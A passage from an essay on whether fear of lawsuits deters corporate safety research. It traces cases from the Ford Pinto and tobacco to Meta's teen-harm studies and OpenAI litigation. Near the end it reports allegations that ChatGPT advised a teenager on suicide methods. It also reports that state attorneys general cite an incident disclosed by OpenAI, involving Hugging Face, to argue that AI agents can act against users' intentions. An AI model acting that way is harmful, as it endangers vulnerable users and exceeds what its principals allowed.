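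The jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5m in compensation and $125m in punitive damages. The trial judge gave him a choice between $3.5m in punitive damages and a new trial, and the appeal court upheld the smaller award. Ford therefore owed him about $6m in all, or 2.4 times his compensation, which is close to the doubling in the example. The $125m figure is better remembered. *L.A. Times Story Mangles the Facts on Punitive Damages* (Horvitz & Levy, 2010) corrects a newspaper report that the appeal court had ordered Ford to pay the full amount.

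Ford improved the Pinto's fuel system for the 1977 model year, when a federal standard for rear impacts took effect. In June 1978 it agreed to recall the older cars. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, counted six deaths in Pinto fires after rear impacts while owners waited for the recall parts. In March 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of criminal charges over the deaths of three young women.

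### The memo in the popular story

The popular version of the Pinto story concerns a different document, a memo. In this version, Ford worked out that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than spending $11 a car on a fix. Grimshaw's lawyers gave a copy of the memo to the journalist Mark Dowie, who made it famous in "Pinto Madness", which *Mother Jones* magazine published in 1977.

The law professor Gary Schwartz took this story apart in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). Ford had sent the memo to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks in cars that roll over. It did not deal with rear impacts. As the tort-reform blog Overlawyered sums up Schwartz's findings, it was about American cars in general and not about Pintos. Ford's analysts compared the yearly benefits and costs of the rule for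 the whole industry:

benefits = 180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 serious burns × $67,000 + 2,100 burned vehicles × $700 = $49.5m

costs = 12.5m vehicles × $11 = $137.5m

The $200,000 came from NHTSA's 1972 estimate of what a road death cost society, most of which was lost earnings. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, the Vanderbilt University economist Viscusi (2015) wrongly says that Ford based it on typical court awards, but he is right that the figure was far too low. Economists now value a life by what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying slightly, or accept in extra wages to increase it slightly. If 10,000 workers each receive an extra $910 a year for a job that will kill one of them each year, they together value one life at $9.1m, the figure that the US transportation department was using in 2015. That is about $1.7m in 1972 prices. Ford's calculation would have favoured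 the rule at any value above about $690,000 per death.

According to Schwartz, the jury never saw the memo because the trial judge excluded it. Viscusi cites Schwartz but says that the memo was used in court to show Ford's disregard for life. The appeal court's opinion fits Schwartz's account better, since the documents it discusses are the crash tests, the deferral report and other Ford studies of fuel tanks. Overlawyered reports that the judge also excluded comparisons that might have helped Ford because they showed that the Pinto was no more likely to explode than other small cars.

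Schwartz's correction does not clear Ford, because the deferral report recorded a real proposal to postpone a cheap safety part to save money. The appeal court upheld the punitive damages and condemned Ford for balancing lives against profits. The popular story is right that a document comparing safety with cost hurt Ford, but that document was the deferral report rather than the one usually cited.

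### General Motors and the Ivey memo

In 1973 Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors (GM), wrote a short memo on what deaths in fuel-fed fires cost the company. He also valued each death at $200,000. For new cars, his sum came to

55 deaths × $200,000 ÷ 5m cars = $2.20 a car

Ivey added that a human life was "really beyond value" and that no car running on flammable fuel could avoid fire in every accident. Notes from a 1981 interview with him by GM's lawyers suggest that he wrote the memo because managers at the company's Oldsmobile division wanted to know how much to spend on fuel systems. But GM maintained that he wrote it on his own initiative and that it played no part in design.

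Lawyers for injured people obtained the memo through discovery. They used it in a 1993 Georgia trial over the death of Shannon Moseley, who burned in a GM pickup truck after a drunk driver hit it. The jury awarded $101m in punitive damages, and according to Viscusi, jurors interviewed afterwards kept repeating that "they knew". A Georgia appeal court threw out the verdict in 1994.

The memo hurt GM more in *Anderson v. General Motors*. A speeding drunk driver hit Patricia Anderson's 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and she, her four children and a family friend were badly burned. Their lawyers argued that GM could have removed the danger by moving the fuel tank nine inches further from the bumper, for $8.59 a car. In July 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $107.6m in compensation and $4.8bn in punitive damages, which it linked to GM's advertising budget. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to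 them," one juror told reporters. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $1.09bn, and the parties settled on undisclosed terms after GM appealed. Even after that cut, GM would have owed 11 times the compensation in total, so the doubling in the example can be far too low.

Viscusi argues that GM's mistake was to put too low a dollar value on a life. At $7m a life, Ivey's method gives a benefit of $77 a car, nine times the cost of moving the tank. That benefit is overstated because the $7m is in 2000 dollars, while Ivey's memo dates from 1973, and prices roughly quadrupled in between. Adjusting for inflation reduces the benefit to about $20, still more than twice the cost. Ivey also counted only one year's deaths, although a safer tank protects people for as long as the car is on the road. Moving the tank would not have prevented every fire, but a better analysis would probably have justified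 it.

### Whether car makers stopped looking

Viscusi believes verdicts like these taught car makers to stop analysing safety. The main evidence is GM's faulty ignition switch, which led to a large recall in 2014. The 315-page report of an investigation GM commissioned mentions no study of the costs and benefits of fixing the switch. GM had told employees to avoid the word "defect" and discouraged comments such as "This is a safety and security issue". Officials classed the switch as a problem of "convenience". The report also described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done but nobody meant to do it.

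An honest analysis would have favoured a recall. Viscusi puts the cost of the recall at $100m, while the 13 deaths GM first acknowledged come to $118m if each life is valued at $9.1m. The careful wording did not save GM money either. Its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths and paid out about $595m, and the company paid $900m to settle a criminal case.

Viscusi calls the link to past lawsuits "a reasonable hypothesis" and concedes that nobody knows whether it is true. The ban on certain words looks like a lawyer's idea, but employees in any large organisation can learn to nod in agreement and then do nothing, even if they don't fear a jury.

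Some of Viscusi's earlier work is also a reason to doubt the hypothesis. Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, compared the four states that did not allow punitive damages with the rest of the country and found no sign that the threat of them made companies safer. If companies ignore that threat when they handle dangerous chemicals, it is less clear why they would respond to it when deciding what to study. One possible answer is that car makers sell in every state, so comparing states reveals little about them. Another is that it is much cheaper to stop writing memos than to redesign a car.

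Ford seems to have responded by involving its lawyers earlier. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that in the early 1980s the company's general counsel's office took the unprecedented step of collecting documents about the handling of the Bronco II, a vehicle prone to rolling over, before Ford launched it. Holding documents back is also risky. In 2003 a Mississippi judge threw out a verdict in Ford's favour because the company had waited until trial to hand over thousands of pages.

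### Tobacco research under lawyers' control

Tobacco companies went much further than car makers to control what their research could prove. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published studies for the company and concluded that they tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore selling an addictive drug. He was considering how the industry should respond to a coming government report on smoking.

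The companies publicly denied both points for decades. In January 1954, their advertisements in more than 400 newspapers disputed the cancer evidence and promised to fund research. In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

The companies ran the research they had promised through a body that became the Council for Tobacco Research. Its scientific advisers chose some projects and the companies' lawyers chose others. According to notes of a 1981 meeting of those lawyers, they had taken charge of certain studies because they feared legal discovery and did not want the work out in the open.

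Lawsuits also affected research inside the companies. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a psychologist at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, a standard sign that a drug may be addictive. Philip Morris blocked publication of his results and closed his laboratory in 1984. DeNoble later testified that Philip Morris had told him his laboratory was producing information that would hurt the company in litigation. His case is stronger evidence that fear of lawsuits can stop safety research than anything from the car industry, although the evidence comes mainly from a scientist the company had dismissed.

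The secrecy worked for about 40 years, during which the companies paid no damages to any smoker. It began to fail in 1994, when thousands of pages that a paralegal had copied and leaked from a law firm working for Brown & Williamson reached a professor in San Francisco. Minnesota then sued the industry and obtained millions of pages through discovery, including papers that the companies had called privileged but a judge released under the crime-fraud exception. In November 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206bn over 25 years, restrict their marketing, close the Council for Tobacco Research and put their documents online.

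Individual smokers also began to win. In 1999 an Oregon jury found that Philip Morris had deceived smokers like Jesse Williams, who had died of lung cancer, about the danger, and ordered the company to pay his widow $79.5m in punitive damages. The award was about 100 times the compensation, and it stood after ten years of appeals that reached the US Supreme Court three times.

The federal government brought a separate case, in which Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the tobacco companies had run a decades-long fraud. She found that their lawyers had told scientists what research to do and what to avoid, vetted the scientists' papers, and devised policies for destroying documents. An earlier appeal ruling prevented her from making the companies give up their profits, so she ordered them to publish corrections instead. These began to appear in newspapers and on television in 2017.

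### Viscusi's mock jurors

None of these trials can show what the jury would have done if the company had made the same decision without an analysis. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested this in an experiment with 489 people eligible for jury service. Each read one version of a story about a car maker that had decided against a safer electrical system. The safer system would have cost $400 a vehicle, or $40m in all, and prevented ten deaths, at $4m per life saved. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. The participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then said whether they would award any and how much.

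In one version, the company had done no analysis. In another, it had valued each life at $800,000, the amount of the court award, much as Ford and GM were said to have done. In a third, it had valued each life at $3m, the figure NHTSA used at the time. At that value, the change would have cost $40m and brought $30m of benefits, so a regulator using the same figure would not have required it.

A follow-up study with 206 people (Viscusi 2002, in *Punitive Damages*) added two versions. In the first, a staff engineer had done an analysis that the company never used. In the second, the company explained that similar studies had led it to make other safety improvements that might save more lives at less cost.

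| What the company did | Share who would award punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1m |
| Analysis at $800,000 a life | About the same | $3.5m |
| Analysis at $3m a life | No lower | $10m |
| Analysis that the company did not use | 89% | $3m |
| Analysis, with an explanation of its benefits | 76% | $1m |

The company that placed the highest value on life received the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that jurors used the company's figure as an anchor, or starting point, and felt they had to exceed it to send a message. According to the summary of an earlier draft, analysis also made punitive awards more frequent, but in these results it mainly made them larger.

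In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun replied that Viscusi's results were unsurprising, given the outrage at Ford for rejecting an $11 change to each Pinto after a cost-benefit analysis. Schwartz had corrected that story nine years earlier. If scholars still believed it, jurors probably did too, and some of Viscusi's participants may have been reacting to what they thought Ford had done.

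The experiments have other weaknesses. People answered alone after reading a short description, without hearing witnesses or arguing with other jurors. A judge would probably have cut the $10m award, which is more than 12 times the compensation, because the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more will rarely be constitutional. Viscusi was also not neutral, since in the 1998 article, partly funded by a grant from Exxon, he argued for abolishing punitive damages against companies in safety and environmental cases.

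The most important detail for AI is that even the company with no analysis "thought there might be some risk", though it did not believe that the risk was significant. 85% of participants still wanted to punish it. This company had made no calculation that put a price on lives, so the experiments suggest that writing one down is dangerous. They do not show that a company does better in court if it never tests its product.

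### Punishing the analysis or the inaction

Viscusi describes other trials in which a car maker's analysis hurt its case. In *Ford v. Stubblefield*, over a fatal fire in a Mustang II, the jury saw a recommendation to save $20.9m by delaying safety measures until 1976, apparently the same one the Pinto jury had seen. In *Jimenez v. Chrysler*, a six-year-old boy was thrown from a minivan and killed. Chrysler had declined to fit a stronger door latch that cost 50 cents a vehicle.

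| Case | Jury's punitive award | After review |
|---|---|---|
| *Grimshaw v. Ford* | $125m | $3.5m |
| *Ford v. Stubblefield* | $8m | $8m |
| *GM v. Moseley* | $101m | Thrown out |
| *Jimenez v. Chrysler* | $250m | Thrown out |
| *Anderson v. GM* | $4.8bn | $1.09bn, then settled |
| *Williams v. Philip Morris* | $79.5m | $79.5m |

In all six cases the jury believed the company had knowingly left a danger in place or lied about it. None of these juries punished a company that had studied a hazard and then fixed it. Of the two awards that survived intact, one rested on a decision to delay safety measures for profit and the other on decades of deceit. Neither depended on a price put on human life. In *Miles v. Ford*, a seatbelt case, Texas courts overturned the punitive damages because Ford's design matched what NHTSA had found acceptable. Six or seven cases are too few to prove much, but judges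 seem to have cared more than jurors about what the company did with its analysis.

The evidence that juries punish companies just for doing such an analysis therefore comes mainly from Viscusi's experiments and a few jurors' remarks. If juries do this, even a careful AI developer has a reason not to write down how it weighs users' safety against the time they spend on its product. It would have much less reason to avoid testing, because a test report like the engineer's doesn't put a dollar value on anyone's life.

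The cases in which a company knew of a danger and did nothing give more support to the worry that developers will avoid testing. But how much they discourage testing depends on the price of the fix, as in the $100m example. Ford could have made the Pinto much safer for $15.30 a car, so the sensible lesson for other car makers was to test and then spend the money. Philip Morris had no such option when DeNoble's rats kept pressing the lever for nicotine, because nicotine was the main reason people bought its cigarettes. An AI developer is in a similar position if the feature that harms some users also keeps the rest coming back, as critics say happens with teenagers on Meta's apps.

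## Meta's research on teenage users, from the 2021 leak to the 2026 settlement

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, started hiring social scientists more than a decade ago to study how its services affected people. In 2021 a former employee leaked some of their findings, and the company had to decide whether to continue the research. Lawsuits have since revealed emails in which executives discussed that choice, and former researchers have described what happened to their work. Meta's case is therefore the best-documented recent test of whether a company studies harm less after its studies have embarrassed it.

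### The leak and Zuckerberg's email

On 14 September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published an article using documents from Frances Haugen, who was then anonymous. In Meta's own research, 32% of teenage girls had said that when they were already unhappy with their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

The next day Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, emailed his top executives to say he was considering changing how the company researched social issues. He had put "privileged and confidential" in the subject line, but New Mexico's attorney general later obtained the email through discovery, and it became public in early 2026. Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a copy of a report by The Verge, quotes it at length.

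Zuckerberg argued that rivals who studied less attracted less blame. Apple, he wrote, "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff". As he understood it, Apple had nobody reviewing content and treated what people did on its services as their own responsibility, so it had never built up a staff to study the trade-offs. "This has worked surprisingly well for them," he added. He thought YouTube was deliberately ignoring its problems, and that Twitter and Snap might lack the resources for such research. Meta reported more child sexual abuse material than other companies, so it appeared to have more of it. He felt Meta deserved praise for its research, but journalists used it to show that the company was not doing enough.

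Some of these comparisons were unfair. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* points out that Apple does not run a social network and that its iMessage carries encrypted private messages. YouTube and Snap have also published work on their users' safety, though Snap began its main index only in 2022. Still, Zuckerberg, whose own company had done such research, was describing the incentive not to look.

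His executives were more inclined to continue the research. Javier Olivan, then a vice-president, replied that leaks would continue but that trying to understand the problems was "the responsible thing to do". He suggested limiting the work to areas where the company saw a clear correlation between a problem and the use of its products. That limit would be hard to apply, because a company often needs a study to find out whether a correlation exists. David Ginsberg, another vice-president, largely agreed with Olivan and said that the research also helped Meta make a good product.

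A few days later Guy Rosen, who led the company's work on platform integrity, set out a range of options. The mildest was to centralise the teams that studied sensitive topics, which would make it easier to control who saw their work. The most extreme was to disband those teams and hire outsiders when Meta needed a study. The executives recommended centralising the teams and planned to announce the change after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified to Congress. Mosseri objected that the news would leak and make it look as if he had been hiding something, so Meta announced the change before he testified on 8 December.

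The reorganization affected about 50 researchers, including those who studied well-being and health (The Star, 2021). Their new head, Pratiti Raychoudhury, gave collaboration as a reason, according to ETCentric's *Meta Reorganizes Research Team and Deploys 'Few-Shot' AI* (2021). Collaboration may have been a reason, but Rosen had also listed control over access as a benefit.

The emails show that Meta's executives considered ending much of this research and decided against it, which is an important point in the company's favor. They also show how much its private discussions differed from its public position. Less than six weeks after writing the email, Zuckerberg told financial analysts that the company had "an open culture" that encouraged discussion and research (Fortune, 2021).

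### What changed for the researchers

By the end of 2021 Meta had put its researchers under closer control. Fox Business' *Facebook's pushback*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article, says the company tried to deter leaks by limiting discussions of subjects such as mental health to people directly involved in a project. Researchers said that they had to submit sensitive work to company lawyers, who sometimes asked them to cut examples of problems from internal posts. In November Meta feared that a talk about how researchers can cope with repeated bad press about their employer would leak, so it dropped the talk from its annual research summit.

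In September 2022 Meta dissolved its Responsible Innovation team, roughly 20 engineers, ethicists and others who looked for possible harms in new products. PetaPixel's *Meta Dissolves the Team Designed to Protect Society from Facebook* (2022) reported that most of them would do similar work in other groups. APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram* quotes a spokesman who called the work "more of a priority than ever, not less". This change and the 2021 reorganisation mainly reassigned staff, so neither proves that Meta did less research.

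Better evidence came in 2025, when six current and former researchers gave Congress sworn statements and thousands of pages of documents. One of them was Jason Sattizahn, who had spent more than six years at Meta and had worked on its virtual-reality products. Answering senators' written questions, Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, wrote that Meta's lawyers reviewed research on sensitive subjects at every stage. They often told him that:

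- he could not run certain studies, because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the results
- he had to change other studies so that they collected less incriminating data
- he could not analyse data in ways that might make the products look harmful
- he had to word reports, and choose who could read them, so as to limit the risk to Meta

He wrote that lawyers edited the results in almost every report he published at Meta after Haugen's leak. When researchers objected, lawyers warned them that following legal advice was the only way to avoid "negative outcomes". Courts have since ruled on whether Meta can keep such advice secret.

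Meta denied that lawyers could approve or reject research projects and said that they never edit results. The two sides also disagree about why Meta erased data from interviews about the sexual harm of a child under 13. A spokeswoman said that privacy law requires a company to delete information collected from children that young without a parent's consent. Sattizahn replied that the researchers had not interviewed the child or gathered identifying details, and that the child's mother had consented. He said Meta explained at the time that keeping the data was "too risky".

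Meta also said that it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. That is about four a month, but without a figure for the years before the leak, nobody can tell whether the number rose or fell. The six researchers had carried out many of these studies themselves. Sattizahn complained that lawyers shaped the studies so that they would not find much, which could be true however many Meta approved. He never claimed that Meta had stopped all such research.

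The six people's account closely resembles what researchers had told The Wall Street Journal nearly four years earlier, though six people in a dispute with their employer are not a random sample of its researchers. TechDefused reports that Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive, also said research teams once worked with relative freedom and no longer seemed to. Meta therefore probably narrowed what its researchers could ask and write about the most sensitive subjects, but the evidence that it did less research overall is much weaker.

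### Fear of leaks and fear of lawsuits

In the passages that The Verge published, Zuckerberg complains about journalists, critics and leaks but does not mention lawsuits, and his executives reply in the same terms. The limits on who could read research and the cancelled talk were also meant to avoid leaks and criticism. Meta might have done all this even if plaintiffs had no right to obtain a company's files. A law that kept safety research out of court would not have removed the worry in Zuckerberg's email, because newspapers could still print leaked studies.

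The lawyers' review is harder to explain by fear of leaks alone. A company that feared only leaks could let researchers run a study and then restrict who read it. Telling researchers that the company should not have the knowledge at all makes more sense as a way to avoid proof of notice in court. Sattizahn and his colleagues understood the lawyers' instructions as a way to give Meta deniability.

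By then Meta had good reason to expect lawsuits. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general began investigating Instagram's effects on children soon after the leak, and dozens of states sued in 2023. The leak had helped create this legal risk, and research that embarrassed Meta in the press could also cost it money in court. From late 2021 onwards, Meta's fear of bad publicity is therefore difficult to separate from its fear of lawsuits.

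Meta had a further reason not to know how old its users were. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts the collection of personal data from children under 13. For a service aimed at the general public, most of the law's duties apply only once the company actually knows that a user is under 13. A company that doesn't ask users their age is therefore better protected under COPPA than in a negligence suit.

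Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified in 2026 that the company took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to these children. Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026) reports him saying that Meta had technology to flag and check accounts that probably belonged to them, potentially millions, but ignored the problem because young children were its future users. Sattizahn gave a similar account of virtual reality at Meta. A senator cited internal documents suggesting that up to 90% of the people in some virtual rooms were under ten, and Sattizahn said a research director had told him that better data on ages would force Meta to remove many accounts. Both men described a commercial motive, which would exist even if nobody could sue.

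### The research in front of juries

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 under the state's consumer-protection law. His office argued that Meta had called its platforms safe while its staff were identifying harms, and that publishing the staff's findings would have corrected the false impression.

Jurors watched a recorded deposition in which the state's lawyers confronted Zuckerberg with internal messages and users' emails, some from as early as 2008, about "problematic" and addictive use. According to *'That's not what we're trying to do'* (Lee, 2026), he answered that people use the word "addictive" colloquially and that Meta wanted to understand such problems to improve its products. Meta's lawyers said the company disclosed risks and worked to remove harmful content. In March 2026 the jury found thousands of violations, each of which counted towards a penalty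 of $375m.

Research hurt Meta here because it contradicted the company's public statements. Meta would have been in a stronger position with the same studies and more candid statements. Saying nothing might not have been enough, though, because the state also accused Meta of failing to disclose what it knew.

In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the whole community. He ordered it to pay another $567m towards remedies, bringing the total to $942m, according to *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'* (Gil, 2026). He also ordered changes to the apps, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18.

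The day after New Mexico's March verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6m to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, who said she had become addicted to their services as a child (ABA Journal, *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech*, 2026). Meta research that came out at the trial indicated that parental supervision could not stop teenagers from using social media compulsively, and that those who had experienced trauma were more likely to overuse it (Perez, *Zuckerberg grilled in court over social media harms on teens*, 2026). These findings would have made it harder for Meta to argue that parents could deal with the problem themselves.

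Evidence other than the research also counted against Meta. The Los Angeles jurors did not find Zuckerberg credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. He had conceded in his New Mexico deposition that he once set employees goals for increasing the time teenagers spent on the platform. Plaintiffs would have had evidence of those goals even if Meta had closed every research team in 2021.

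YouTube's loss counts against the theory in Zuckerberg's email. If he was right that YouTube avoided studying harm, doing so did not protect it from a finding of negligence. But this is only one verdict, and he may have been wrong about how much YouTube knew.

The biggest case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Twenty-nine states had sued together in 2023, and California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first. They alleged that Meta had designed its apps to hook young users, lied about the risks and broken COPPA. Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, told the jury that the company was sensitive to the risks to teenagers, tried to address them and did not deceive anyone, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026).

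Béjar, who had returned to Meta as a safety contractor from 2019 to 2021, testified that the company did not use its safety research to improve its products, despite what it said in public. He said engineers had good ideas for showing young people less content about eating disorders, but after review each idea was "whittled down to a little pebble", as Fortune (2026) reports. Volichenko, another former employee, said that his team had wanted Instagram's "take a break" reminders switched on automatically for younger teenagers. He testified that Meta refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Those metrics measured how long and how often people used its products. The Journal (2026) reports that he left the company soon afterwards.

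If Béjar and Volichenko are right, Meta had found hazards that were expensive to fix, because the fixes would have reduced the use of its apps. Unlike the company in the $100m example, which could still choose not to test, Meta had already done much of the research, so it had to either pay for the fixes or leave a record of rejecting them.

Plaintiffs in the California cases also compared Meta's private findings with its published ones. According to The Markup (2026), their brief claimed that Meta's researchers had found "mild" problematic use among 55% of Facebook users and "severe" problems among 3.1%. The company then published only the 3.1% figure, calling it an upper bound on problematic use in the United States. Previn Warren, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, called that a lie. If the brief is accurate, readers of the published figure had little idea that more than half of users had reported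 some difficulty. Meta might reply that mild problems did not meet its definition of problematic use, and it said that the lawsuits oversimplified young people's mental health.

Some of the awkward documents did not come from researchers. Fortune (2026) reports that the Oakland jury saw one about how Meta responds to regulators, which included the line "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine".

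On 26 August, in the trial's second week, Meta agreed to pay $17bn and add child-safety measures to its platforms. CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026) reports that the deal resolved the claims of 47 states, and that Meta called it an important step and urged other social media companies to follow. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) gives slightly higher figures: 48 states and up to $18bn. The agreement also ended a separate trial in Tennessee. New Mexico did not take part because it had already won, and Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

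The $17bn settlement is far larger than either verdict, but it would be wrong to attribute all of it to the research. No jury ruled on the evidence, and the states could have sought billions for the COPPA and design claims as well as for deception, so it is hard to say how much of the settlement was due to the research.

The verdicts are not final. The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the $6m award, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. The Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within days. Meta also said it would appeal the New Mexico verdict.

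Meta's defence in this litigation includes Section 230, a 1996 law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Shortly before the Oakland trial, a federal appeals court declined to hear Meta's argument at that stage. It held that the law can provide a defence to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. A company that relies on Section 230 may therefore have to hand over its files and go through a trial before it learns whether the defence works.

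Tighter control over research does not seem to have protected Meta much. The findings that Haugen leaked already existed, and lawyers could ask for the rest. Controlling the research also produced new evidence against the company, including Zuckerberg's email and sworn statements from researchers who objected. Meta might have been better off never hiring social scientists, as Zuckerberg thought Apple had been, but restricting their work after hiring them could not put it back in that position.

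### The warning for AI companies

Days after the March verdicts, Vanian (2026) suggested in the CNBC article *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that AI companies might now reconsider research on how AI affects its users. OpenAI and Anthropic had hired many researchers to do this work and publish their findings. With AI's harmful effects attracting more attention, Vanian wrote, those companies must ask whether it is in their interest to keep funding the research or to suppress it.

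AI companies may be more vulnerable to lawsuits than Meta was. In *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, Olson (2026) reports that legal experts do not think Section 230 covers AI models, because the models create their own content. Zuckerberg could argue that other people wrote the posts that upset teenagers on Instagram, but an AI company can't make that argument when its own chatbot tells a teenager to skip meals. Olson also expects records of internal warnings, testing and product decisions to influence judges and juries in AI cases. The $42B total includes an unrelated privacy case.

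Vanian's warning is plausible, but a company that read the Meta cases closely could draw other lessons. New Mexico won by showing a gap between what Meta knew and what it said. An AI company can avoid such a gap by publishing its findings or making more modest claims about safety. In Oakland, the former employees complained that Meta had rejected their proposals, and an AI company can adopt its researchers' proposals when they are affordable. Stopping the research is attractive mainly to a company that expects to find something it is unwilling to fix or disclose.

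Such a company could stop only some of its safety research. Most of the damaging studies at Meta were about people, such as how teenage girls felt about their bodies or how many users could not control the time they spent. AI developers also test the models themselves, which they can do without asking users anything. Researchers quoted in the CNBC article fear that AI companies will concentrate on these technical questions and pay less attention to the effects on people, especially children, according to The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*. A developer could keep publishing papers about its models' behaviour but stop asking teenagers how its chatbot made them feel. Outsiders might not notice, because AI companies already publish much less about how their products affect people in everyday use than about how their models behave.

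## AI developers' test results, messages and logs in lawsuits

By March 2026, a federal judge had ordered OpenAI to hand over more than 100 million ChatGPT conversations, many internal messages and parts of its president's journal to the publishers and authors suing it over copyright. None of these records are safety tests, which matter most in the suits over suicides and violence that followed conversations with ChatGPT. Those suits began later and have moved more slowly.

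### The testing dispute in *Raine v. OpenAI*

The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods of suicide and offered to help draft his note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The family also says OpenAI cut the planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o, the model he used, from months to a week. In response, OpenAI points to its testing record and public scorecard.

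A week of testing is not necessarily careless, because a developer can run thousands of scripted conversations in a day. It matters more whether any of them resembled a long exchange with a suicidal teenager. The family's best document would probably be an internal schedule that allowed months for the work, because it would show that OpenAI missed a standard set by its own staff. Without one, the family would need experts to say how long careful testing takes. Either way, the family would have to show that longer testing would have revealed the danger and led OpenAI to act on it.

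OpenAI has made its test results harder to withhold by relying on its testing. The company can present the scorecard as proof that it took care, and the family's lawyers can compare the published scores with whatever the company left out.

No jury has weighed any of this yet. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the Raines' case with eleven other suits against OpenAI (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, and the Raines opposed it. The judge froze all twelve cases until a single judge could take them over. Until then, the parties could not file motions to force disclosure, but they still had to discuss gaps in the answers they had already exchanged. The Raines therefore had to wait alongside families who had sued in November or later.

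In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that a central dispute was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If OpenAI wins that point, the families could lose their strict-liability claims but could still argue negligence, for which the company's testing matters more. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that a defendant who wins on legal grounds may still have to go through broad discovery into its internal testing and risk assessments beforehand.

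The grouping covers only cases in California's state courts. In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI may therefore have to answer similar requests in several courts at once.

Evidence from one case can also end up in another. Executives gave sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its charitable mission. MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the judge in the copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to hand over the depositions of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella. A company will therefore underestimate the cost of a damaging record if it considers only one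 lawsuit.

### What the states took from OpenAI's own statements

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They mainly allege that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Much of their evidence was already public. The states cite an unfulfilled promise to devote a larger share of computing power to safety research, warnings from whistleblowers, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app.

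To argue that AI agents can commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, the states also cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Iowa adds a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, so a developer can face claims over tests it ran as well as tests it skipped.

The states had many complaints against OpenAI besides the incident it disclosed, including suicides, dangerous medical advice and the collection of children's data. If OpenAI had hidden the incident and the states had discovered it later, their deception claims would have been stronger. Still, a cautious lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should have said less, because its opponents could quote the admissions immediately, while any credit for candour will have to come later, from a judge or jury.

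### The ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI keeps chats in searchable tables for 30 days and then deletes them or compresses them for storage, according to the motion for sanctions that the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed in July.

In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles these disputes, ordered OpenAI to preserve all logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. Wang's *Order* (2025) came four months after the publishers first complained to the court about deletions. Altman publicly promised to fight any demand that compromised users' privacy.

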